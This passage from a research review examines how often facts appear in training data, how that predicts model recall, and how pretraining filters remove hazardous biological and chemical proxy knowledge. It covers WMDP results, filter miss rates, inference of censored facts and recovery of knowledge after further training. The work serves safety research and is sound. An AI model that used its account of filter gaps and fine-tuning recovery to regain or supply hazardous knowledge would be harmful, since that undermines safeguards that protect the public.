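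BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55 per cent of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose by an average of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. Other models, from 125 million parameters upwards, showed the same pattern.

People who answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them did best on the ones about rare facts, so the wording at least does not explain why models do worse on them. Kandpal and colleagues then ran a more direct test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, picked 100 questions from each band, deleted every relevant document and trained the model again from scratch. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had started with many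 relevant documents, and about as badly on the rare ones, which the first had mostly failed. The second model also had 30 per cent less training, which made it slightly worse in general, but the result is still good evidence that the documents cause the recall.

Those deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, which is a lot of text for 100 questions per band. Most of it was presumably deleted because of the common facts, whose entities appear together all over the web. This is the same problem as the brass frame in the lighthouse example, but in a real corpus.

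Kandpal and colleagues also compared five collections of text, including C4 and Wikipedia. Ranking facts by how often they appeared gave a similar order in each collection, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). Researchers who can't inspect a closed corpus can therefore count facts in an open one and probably get nearly the right order. The match might be weaker for specialist science, especially if a developer has licensed journals that aren't on the open web.

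### Why a shared mention is not a statement

All these counts are too high. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matched document for each of 300 questions, only 33 per cent of the documents had enough information to answer the question. Another 27 per cent had something relevant, and the rest had nothing useful. For example, a page can name Dante and Florence because it lists Italian poets and Italian cities. So "10 relevant documents" may include only three or four that state the fact, and the bands don't measure how many exposures a model needs.

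Ambiguous names add to the problem, because a word like "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. *LMEnt* labelled every entity in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and compared searches of these labels with ordinary name searches. More than 97 per cent of the passages found through the labels concerned the right entity. For a name search that ignored capital letters and accepted nicknames, that share fell to 27 per cent as the search returned more passages.

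Counting one name instead of two is an even worse way to predict what a model recalls. For questions whose two entities rarely appeared together, Kandpal and colleagues found that the count for either entity alone was unrelated to accuracy. In *LMEnt*, too, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted recall better than the count for either one, and better than how often people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. The search of the Apertus data for chemical terms counted single names, so it is a particularly poor guide to what a model trained on that data can recall.

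### Do larger models gain on common facts or rare ones?

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a match for a fact each time a single sentence named both of its entities, which is stricter than matching across a whole document but still doesn't check what the sentence states. The models chose between several possible answers for each fact, and got 79 to 89 per cent right for facts with at least 1,024 matches and 26 to 33 per cent right for the rest.

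The researchers also fitted a curve to the results, where x is the number of matches:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that a model learns more from each match. For the best model, α was 0.12, which gives a 12 per cent chance of a correct answer with no matches, 19 per cent with one, 34 per cent with 10 and 49 per cent with 100. The curve is too low for the most common facts. It gives about 62 per cent at 1,000 matches, but the model got 85 per cent right for facts with more matches than that. The chance rises gradually, as Gu and colleagues expected for facts of mixed difficulty, without the sudden jump seen in some planted-fact experiments.

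The larger models in this experiment gained mainly on rare facts. *LMEnt* instead found that going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts whose entities appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly helped with rarer ones.

Differences in testing may explain much of this. Christoph and colleagues' models already scored near the maximum on common facts, so they had little room to improve. They also only had to rank a given set of answers, which even a weak memory of the fact makes easier. The *LMEnt* models had to produce the answer, and a weak memory may not be enough for that. If so, as models get larger, they become able to recognise a rare fact before they can state it. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP would then detect rare knowledge in smaller models than a test requiring a written answer would.

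### A formula for model size and topic frequency

The most ambitious attempt to combine the two influences is by Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked models for ten real publications on each of 24 topics. These ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked every reference against bibliographic databases, and each topic got a score from 0 to 1 for how accurate and relevant its references were. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this formula fitted best:

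score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters (the fitted values only make sense if it is in billions) and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, so extra size or extra text helps most when a model is on the verge of knowing a topic. The formula gives these scores:

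| Parameters | Topic with 32 works | Topic with 10,000 works | Topic with 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store far more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up traces of others, which act as noise. Repetition in the training data strengthens the fact's signal. A larger model has more directions, so its facts overlap less and the noise falls. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise. The researchers note that their results are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

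Model size alone accounts for 42 per cent of the variation in the scores, and topic frequency for another 18 per cent. Other factors, including how developers trained each model, account for the remaining 40 per cent. The scores of two models of the same size could differ by up to 0.23.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a model ten times larger does as well on a topic as the smaller model does on one with about 1,600 times more publications. This 1,600-fold difference is far larger than the 14-fold drop in threshold that Gu and colleagues measured with planted facts. The two numbers measure different things, because a topic with a thousand times more papers also contains many more separate facts, and each fact appears far less than a thousand times more often. The planted-fact figure is probably the better guide for a single fact, while the formula is probably better for estimating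 how well a model knows a field.

Other results from the same project also suggest that larger models recall rarer information. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But even DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

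Nobody knows how large a model would have to be to close that gap. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The newer formula gives an estimate of tens of trillions of parameters for a score of 0.90 on the school dropout topic. The tasks differ, and both estimates go far beyond the size of any model tested, so developers can't use either to predict when models will recall rare hazardous facts.

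### When frequency matters less, or not at all

How often a subject appeared in a model's training data may also affect how easily the model learns new facts about it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) further trained three finished models on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. The best predictor of whether a model learned the new facts was how common the person or place already was. Models learned facts about common ones but often forgot them within a few rounds of training. They learned little about rare ones, and in several cases nothing.

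Rare subjects probably also had fewer mentions in the updated pages, so earlier familiarity may not fully explain the result. But the result fits the idea that a model learns a new fact more easily when it has already learned related material. If so, the document count for a hazardous fact understates how much text supports it, because ordinary writing about the same subject also helps the model learn it.

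*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found, in contrast, no correlation between how strong a model must be to acquire a criterion and how often the words in the criterion's name appear in training data. The study covered 1,270 criteria that people use to judge writing and other work, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labelled texts by a criterion, and a second model tried to write down the rule from the labelled texts. The researchers then checked whether that rule reproduced the first model's labels on new texts. Some criteria passed this test with fairly weak models and others only with strong ones. "Active voice", for example, is a common phrase, but the criterion passed only with stronger models.

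This doesn't overturn the relation between counts and recall, because a criterion is a skill rather than a fact. Every document that contains a well-built joke is an example of a criterion such as surprise, whether or not it uses the word, so the word's frequency is a poor guide to how many examples a model has read. Searching for terms can therefore be nearly useless for predicting a skill. If part of a hazardous capability is judgement, such as noticing that a procedure is going wrong, counting documents that name the subject may not reveal whether a model has it.

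### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how much less likely a model would have been to give an answer if a particular document had been missing from its training data. Unlike counting, which starts from documents that look relevant, this technique makes no assumption about what a relevant document looks like.

The exact way to find out is to remove the document and train the model again, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions approximate the result:

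1. Calculate which small change to the model's parameters would make the answer more likely.
2. Calculate which small change the document itself produces when the model trains on it.
3. Compare the two changes, allowing for how strongly the rest of the training data holds each parameter in place. If they point the same way, the document helped. If they point in opposite directions, it hurt, and if they are unrelated, it made no difference.

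In symbols, influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L. ∇f is the direction that most increases the log probability f of the answer, and ∇L is the direction that most increases the model's error L on the document. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to ∇L. H describes how quickly the error on the whole training set grows as the parameters move. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too big to calculate, so researchers use a simplified version.

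The best-known application to this question is Ruis, Mozes and colleagues' *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they wrote 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematics, such as calculating the slope of a line. They then ranked five million pieces of the training data by their influence on each answer.

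For the factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. At least for arithmetic, the data did contain answers. For 13 of the 20 questions, the researchers found documents containing steps of the solution, but these documents had little influence.

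Text that showed the method did influence the mathematical answers. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. Factual questions mostly had separate sets of influential documents, and each document usually influenced the answer more than documents did for the mathematical questions.

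The search may have been too small to establish that facts come from few documents and methods from many. Ruis and colleagues could search only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, and the most influential documents for mathematics may be rare and missing from that sample. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents they did find were clearly about the right method.

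Influence was not spread more evenly for mathematics either. With the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, though the researchers say this may be noise. They suggest that a model may need to read a fact many times to memorise it, and some answers appeared several times among the top 500 documents. A fact may therefore depend on many documents, all of which state it. The documents that a method depends on can replace one another, so losing any one of them matters little.

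Many of the documents containing answers to factual questions were in languages other than English, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Models may therefore transfer real facts about people and places between European languages more easily than they transferred Gaber and colleagues' invented facts between English and Arabic. If so, an English-only filter would leave more of the knowledge in place.

### What facts that occur once can teach

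The evidence so far suggests that a fact in a single document is almost useless to a model, but one recent experiment complicates this. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied "monofacts", which are facts that occur exactly once in a training set. They changed the share of monofacts and measured what the models could do afterwards, rather than tracing influence.

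Their theory starts from an old result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose someone has 1,000 repair records for lighthouse lenses, and 300 of them concern a lens that appears in no other record. Then about 30 per cent of future records will probably concern lenses not yet on file. A high share of one-off items suggests that much remains unseen. If a model's confidence matches the data, a similar share of its guesses should therefore be things it has never read.

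Some of those guesses will be true and others false. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove limits on how often they are true. If μ is the share of monofacts, and the model's confidence is accurate and the training set large, then roughly:

α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ chance of a true new statement ≤ β × μ

α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible but unread statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's new guesses that aren't even plausible. If μ doubles, both limits double.

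To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, on data about materials or about how stretches of DNA regulate genes. They kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share that were one-off from zero to 100 per cent. For materials, an example counted as one-off if no other example combined the same chemical elements. They then tested whether the models could name materials added to a public database after the models' training data ended.

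As the share of one-off examples rose, the models named more of the new materials and also did better on the DNA task. The effect remained when the researchers held the number of element combinations constant, so the variety of combinations alone doesn't explain it. False answers also became more common when the test materials came from the same period as the training data. The benefit disappeared when the models trained on the data three or five times, perhaps because they began to memorise the examples instead of learning from them.

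These results are compatible with poor recall of rare facts. A model can forget nearly every example it reads once and still learn the pattern behind thousands of them. A rare document may therefore matter for filtering even if the model can't repeat its contents. Deleting a whole class of such documents could remove the ability to extrapolate, even though deleting any one of them would change almost nothing. But the experiment used small, uniform training sets made for one task, and DNA examples alone did not improve performance on materials. It is unknown whether scattered one-off facts in a general corpus have the same effect.

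### Inferring what no document states

The lighthouse example included a fact that a reader can work out even though no document states it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Connecting the Dots* whether models can work out hazardous knowledge that a developer has censored in the same way, and tested this with harmless substitutes.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements giving the distance and direction from known cities to a place called only "City 50337". None of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of it, and no single statement was enough to identify it. They then asked the model to name the city without showing it the statements or letting it reason in writing, and it answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. It could also often pick out a typical food of the place, which requires knowing the country.

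In another task, models trained on the results of individual coin flips had to judge whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Their answers were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80 per cent coin consistently gave "80 per cent" a higher probability than models trained on the 70 per cent coin did. The researchers used these probabilities to match 30 of 32 models to the right coin. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents. Models could also write down some simple mathematical functions after seeing only inputs and outputs, but they failed on others. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

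Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it in cases that mattered for safety. One reason for caution still applies, which is that their training set contained little besides the roughly 5,000 statements pointing to each hidden city, while hints about a censored fact would be fewer, less uniform and mixed into a lot of unrelated text.

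The hidden-city experiment is also out of date because it didn't allow step-by-step reasoning, which current models use routinely and which lets them combine remembered facts when answering a question. The test therefore probably understates what a current model can derive from a few well-known premises, though it is less informative about facts that need thousands of weak hints.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related form of inference, in which models use facts from earlier training data to explain examples they see later. It also discusses earlier findings that models learn more from sources that have proved reliable than from unreliable ones. If that holds in ordinary training, a hint in a textbook could influence a model more than the same hint on a forum, and simply counting documents would miss the difference.

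### From harmless facts to hazardous ones

The evidence in this section comes from trivia, bibliographies, school mathematics, materials and puzzles, so applying it to hazardous knowledge is an inference. The most plausible reading is that specific facts depend on the relatively few documents that state them, while general methods draw on many interchangeable documents. If so, filtering out text about a hazardous subject should reduce a model's recall of details such as an exact quantity or the result of an obscure experiment. It should reduce general laboratory or programming skill much less, because a model can learn that from ordinary science and code.

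The weakness of this reading is that the methods Ruis and colleagues studied were also extremely common. Textbooks everywhere explain how to calculate a slope. A model may have to learn a procedure described in only three papers the way it learns rare facts, one step at a time and with too few exposures to most of the steps. Whether the knowledge is a method may matter less than how widely it is taught.

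The effect of filtering also depends on whether a model can infer the missing knowledge from other things it knows. The computer scientists Kalai and Vempala, whose theory Uzunoglu and colleagues extend, separate arbitrary facts, which a model can only learn by reading them, from systematic ones, which follow from rules. The 1890s putty recipe is arbitrary, so a model trained without the three documents that contain it could not work out the exact proportions, although a capable model might suggest a different recipe that works. The warning about rock-hard cement is systematic, and a model can infer it from what it knows about brass and glass. Filtering should therefore work best on hazardous details that people found by trial and error and rarely wrote down, and worst on conclusions that any well-trained chemist or biologist could reach from a textbook.

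## Training language models with hazardous subjects removed

Researchers can also study hazardous subjects with Kandpal and colleagues' method of removing documents and training the model again. This is expensive because they must train a new model for each version of the filter. The largest public experiment of this kind on hazardous proxy knowledge is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the other main experiment.

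In the headline results, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than chance on one kind of test, while Anthropic's filtered model kept two thirds of its above-chance score. The gap is much smaller when the models are compared on similar questions.

### How the Deep Ignorance models were built and tested

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from an English web corpus of about 410 million documents. The final 50 billion were half web text and half specialist material, such as academic papers, Wikipedia and practice questions. The researchers included more science than usual in this final stage so that the unfiltered model would know enough for them to detect any loss of knowledge from filtering.

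The filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. In the second, a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) clears the flagged documents that look harmless. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the final training stage. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Even the two-stage version increased the computation required by less than 1 per cent.

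The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the model is given four answers and picks one. For their main multiple-choice test, the researchers dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could all pick the right answer without being shown the question. In the fill-in form, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing should score about 25 per cent on either form.

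On the fill-in questions, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 per cent and the strictly filtered model scored 24.4 per cent. Three models that used the classifier in one or both parts of training scored between 25.2 and 26.8 per cent. With 1,076 questions, a model guessing at random would often score one or two percentage points above or below 25 per cent, so the four lower scores are consistent with random guessing.

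Filtering barely changed the models' general ability. The strict filter lowered the score on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, from 44.9 to 43.2 per cent, and the average over four general benchmarks by half a point. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage. Scores in school and college biology also fell little. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the biology check because those subjects overlap with WMDP, so the experiment doesn't show how much legitimate knowledge of virology the models lost.

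A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer multiple-choice questions about science. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two percentage points on the WMDP questions and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

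### What the filter flagged

In the final training stage, most flagged documents came from a collection of academic papers, and those the researchers read were often biomedical, public health and virology papers. Scientific papers were also a common source of likely proxy knowledge in the web text, where articles about the social and economic effects of the COVID-19 pandemic were common false positives.

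Some of the documents removed by mistake had little to do with biology. Those removed from the final stage included a news report on oil prices, a page about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting code from copying, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. The classifier had checked all four and failed to clear them. The researchers think the filter's false-positive rate is probably high, but they read only a few documents from each source and didn't measure its errors on the real corpus.

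### What 8.42 per cent shows

The strict filter removed about 34.5 million web documents. Removing them, along with the flagged documents in the final stage, lowered the fill-in score to chance, so the model couldn't learn what this test measures from the documents that remained. The figure is therefore an upper bound on how widely the needed documents are spread, not an estimate of their number, because nobody measured how few documents could be removed with the same result.

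The bound is very loose, at about 27,000 removed documents for every biology question in WMDP, and some of those documents were about oil prices and basketball. In the lighthouse example, if a filter removed all 150,000 lighthouse documents, the model would do equally badly on questions about the putty recipe, which was in three of them, and the brass frame, which was in 30,000. Its test results therefore wouldn't show which fact was rare.

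Learning the tested facts may also require documents that state none of them. Mousavi and colleagues' results suggest that models learn new facts more easily when the subject is familiar. If so, removing background documents on virology could make it harder for a model to learn the tested facts from the documents that remain.

Other models in the same project narrow the range somewhat. For one model, the classifier filtered the data throughout training and removed only some of the flagged documents, yet the model still scored 25.7 per cent on the fill-in questions. Removing fewer than 34.5 million documents was therefore enough, although the researchers don't report how many this filter removed from the web text.

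A much lighter filter removed 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million, and 2.02 per cent of those in the final stage. O'Brien and colleagues left its results out of their paper, but EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a documentation page from the non-profit research group that led the project, lists them. With the light filter, the model's fill-in score was 29.4 per cent, which is 4.4 points above chance, compared with 11.3 points above chance without filtering. The light filter therefore removed about 61 per cent of the above-chance score. The strict filter removed about 31 million more web documents to eliminate the rest.

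This is probably the best evidence in either experiment on how the knowledge is spread. It suggests that much of it is in the documents that most resemble specialist papers on the subject, with the rest spread more thinly across a much larger group. The 61 per cent is rough, since each figure comes from a single training run and sampling error alone could move it by a dozen percentage points or more. It also doesn't set a minimum, because a better classifier might have achieved the same with far fewer documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect that better filters could do more while removing much less.

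The project also gives some evidence of where in the training data the models learned these facts. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model already scored 36.1 per cent on the fill-in questions before the final stage, which included millions of academic papers but raised the score by only 0.3 points. The model had therefore learned nearly everything this test could detect from a web corpus. That corpus also contained scientific papers, so the knowledge wasn't necessarily ordinary, but a developer couldn't have kept it out just by leaving specialist collections out of the final stage.

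These findings all apply to one fairly weak model. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent on the full set of biology questions, while six other open-weight models of similar or smaller size scored between 61 and 72 per cent, probably because they had trained on far more text. The unfiltered model had therefore never learned many of the tested facts. A larger model can learn from fewer exposures, so it might pick up facts from documents that the filter missed, even though there were too few of them to teach this model.

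### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) had a wider target, harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document in the pretraining data for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To keep the two datasets equal in size, they drew the filtered one from a larger pool, so the filtered model trained on other documents in place of the removed ones.

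The filtering threshold affects how much harmless science is removed along with the harmful text. Chen and colleagues found that the main losses from aggressive filtering were in ordinary chemistry and biology, and they chose a threshold at which none of their tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop.

At that threshold, accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. That is only 2.9 points, but a model that knew nothing would still get 25 per cent by guessing, so the comparison should start from there:

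- above-chance score without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- above-chance score with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- share removed: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 33 per cent

The above-chance score fell by a third. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 39 per cent.

Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the data they removed, and they describe the model only as medium-sized. Their result therefore can't provide an upper bound like the one from *Deep Ignorance*, but it does show that a filter can measurably reduce proxy knowledge without detectably harming performance in ordinary science.

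### Comparing the two results

The same calculation works for O'Brien and colleagues' models. The "harder to guess" questions in this table are those left after the researchers dropped the 405 that other models could guess.

| Filter | Questions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Above-chance score that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict | Fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | none |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict | Multiple choice, all | 52.8% | 39.9% | 54% |
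| O'Brien and colleagues, strict | Multiple choice, harder to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 58% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, light | Fill-in | 36.3% | 29.4% | 39% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, light | Multiple choice, harder to guess | 43.0% | 38.0% | 72% |
| Chen and colleagues | Multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 67% |

The near-chance result holds only for the fill-in questions. On multiple-choice questions, more than half of the above-chance score remained even with the strict filter. Chen and colleagues' result falls between those of the strict and light filters, so the two experiments agree more closely than their headline results suggest.

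There are three likely reasons why so much of the multiple-choice score survives.

Some text on the hazardous subjects probably got through the filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they used documents written by a language model. The classifier that did best on these needed too much computation to run on the whole corpus. When they used it to double-check what a classifier needing less computation had flagged, filtering no longer lowered the WMDP score. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, the classifier they chose may also have missed more than its test scores suggest.

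Ordinary science may also supply some of the answers. A general textbook may explain how a laboratory technique works, and a filter designed to spare textbooks will leave that explanation in the training data. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, however, the strictly filtered model still did reasonably well on college biology but no better than chance on the fill-in questions. Ordinary biology evidently wasn't enough for a model of that size to identify the right answer unaided, though it may have been enough to rule out a wrong option. Ruling out one of four options on every question and guessing among the rest would give a score of about 33 per cent, close to the strictly filtered model's 35.4 per cent.

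The remaining possibility is that models can guess the answers from the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped only the questions that all three of their test models could guess, so some guessable ones probably remain. They also added to the training data scientific papers rewritten to contain false biology, hoping to suppress the knowledge further, but this often raised the WMDP score. False statements shouldn't teach a model correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the papers made the model more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting hints in the questions.

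Elimination and guessing probably explain most of the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model's remaining score. If the filter had missed a lot of relevant text, the model should have done better than chance on the fill-in questions too. This isn't certain, because fill-in questions are harder and might not detect weak knowledge that a list of options would reveal. Chen and colleagues report no fill-in test for Anthropic's model, so their results can't show which explanation applies to it.

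Several differences could account for the rest of the gap between the experiments. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Chen and colleagues set their threshold to protect ordinary science and may have removed far less. O'Brien and colleagues also limited both their filter and their test to biology, and they took their keywords from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP questions. Their filter was therefore unusually well matched to the test, and a developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge in general would have no such collection. Chen and colleagues covered several types of weapon and don't report which WMDP questions they used or whether they excluded guessable ones.

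The models also started from different levels. Anthropic's unfiltered model beat chance by 8.7 points, while O'Brien and colleagues' model beat it by 27.8 points on the full question set. Suppose, for illustration, that guessing adds four points to any model's score, whatever it has read. Those four points would be 46 per cent of the first model's margin but only 14 per cent of the second's. No filter can remove them, so the same filter would look much less effective on the weaker model. Size may matter too, since *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Rathi and Radford found filtering reduced knowledge of the target domain more in larger models.

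### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering seems to work less well when the aim is to prevent a kind of behaviour. Maini and colleagues trained small models on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and found that these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

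O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on two of those models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, to see how readily they complied with harmful requests. Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered one was only slightly more resistant to further training aimed at making it comply, and much less resistant to one type of prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that Maini and colleagues' explanation applies only to propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact, so removing abusive text doesn't take away anything it needs. But it can't report the result of an obscure experiment it has never read about. In the 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues still present both this explanation and the claim that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents as suspicions. The only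 limit their experiments put on the size of that subset is about 34.5 million web documents.

The contrast is plausible, but the experiments behind it differ in several ways. The models filtered for toxicity were about a quarter of the size, the filters were different, and the researchers had another model grade the answers for compliance instead of asking factual questions.

Frequency alone might also explain the contrast between knowledge and behaviour. Arguments and insults appear in novels, court reports and film scripts, and every helpful answer to a harmless question trains a model to comply with requests. No realistic filter could remove all of that. If frequency is the explanation, knowledge that ordinary science constantly repeats would be almost as hard to remove as these behaviours. The practical skills involved in a real hazard, such as noticing that a procedure is going wrong,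 could be anywhere between rare facts and these behaviours in how hard they are to remove.

### Further training and information in the prompt

A low test score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the unfiltered model with a technique that disrupts its internal processing when the subject comes up. Its score on the harder-to-guess multiple-choice questions fell to 27 per cent, lower than with filtering alone, even though it had been trained on every document.

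Filtering stood out because the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one after substantial further training on the subject. This would fit the idea that the knowledge comes from relatively few documents, since a model that could rebuild it from common material should recover quickly. But the evidence is mixed. Filtering alone had a much less durable effect in *DETER*, though that study used smaller models and a far broader subject, medicine. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information is the only reason the *Deep Ignorance* models were slow to recover.

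Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. When a question came with the summary of a paper containing the answer, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. For a model that can search the web, the number of training documents containing a fact therefore matters less than whether a search can find one of them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the document without the model's help. They also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use material.

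## What remains when filters miss documents or passages

No filter catches everything. The number of documents it leaves in the corpus depends on its recall and on how many there were to begin with:

documents missed = document count × (1 − recall)

A filter with 98 per cent recall will miss about one of 50 documents that state a rare fact, and about 1,000 of 50,000 that state a common one. The same filter can therefore almost eliminate the rare fact from the training data while leaving a model plenty of chances to learn the common one.

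These document counts are invented, but the recall is realistic. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues has 98 per cent recall but only 44 per cent precision.

### Why misses cluster

The formula gives an average, which is a good guide to a single fact only if the filter's mistakes are independent. In that case, a filter with 98 per cent recall would catch all 50 documents about 36 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 50) and would almost never miss all 50.

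In practice, a filter's mistakes are rarely independent, because classifiers tend to treat similar documents alike and documents that state the same fact are often similar. Suppose the only 50 documents on a certain lighthouse lens are auction catalogues, and the filter has learned to classify auction catalogues as harmless. It will probably miss all 50. If it does, but catches every document on 49 other equally common facts, its average recall is still 98 per cent, and a developer who checks only the average won't notice that recall for the lens is zero.

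Recall also varies between subjects. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tried to filter astronomy, Chinese and the programming language Rust out of web text, using the same kind of simple classifier on the first 512 tokens of each document. Whatever threshold they set, about 10 per cent of the astronomy text got through, compared with 3 per cent of the Rust and 1 per cent of the Chinese. Chinese characters are easy to recognise, while the vocabulary of astronomy probably overlaps more with ordinary writing. Hazardous science is likely to be closer to astronomy in this respect.

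A published recall figure also depends on the accuracy of the labels used to measure it. The medical filter in *DETER* removed 99 per cent of medical documents at a precision of 45 per cent. With the threshold that best balanced recall and precision, 15 per cent of the medical documents would have stayed in the corpus. These figures rely on labels from another language model, which agreed well but not perfectly with 300 labels the researchers assigned by hand. If the labelling model and the filter overlook the same branch of medicine, the measured recall won't count those documents as missed.

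A model can still learn a fair amount about a subject when a filter misses only a small share of the text on it. When Marosi and Antal left 3 per cent of the Rust text in the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters, the model correctly predicted 52 per cent of Rust-specific terms. An unfiltered model that was equally good at predicting other text got 76 per cent. When the models wrote short Rust functions, 18 per cent of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45 per cent of the unfiltered model's. The filtered model presumably learned some of this from other programming languages, not just from the remaining Rust text.

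### Passages inside documents that a filter keeps

A filter that sorts whole documents can also leave knowledge behind even when it classifies every document correctly, because a document mostly about something else may contain a few useful sentences. Rathi and Radford measured how much this matters by comparing document filtering with filtering individual tokens. They targeted medical knowledge and used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

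They filtered tokens in two ways. In one, the model still read the medical words but received no training on predicting them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaced the words, so the model never read them. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted medical articles, and converted the result into an effective compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

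For the largest models, document filtering caused a roughly 30-fold slowdown, meaning the filtered model was as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold.

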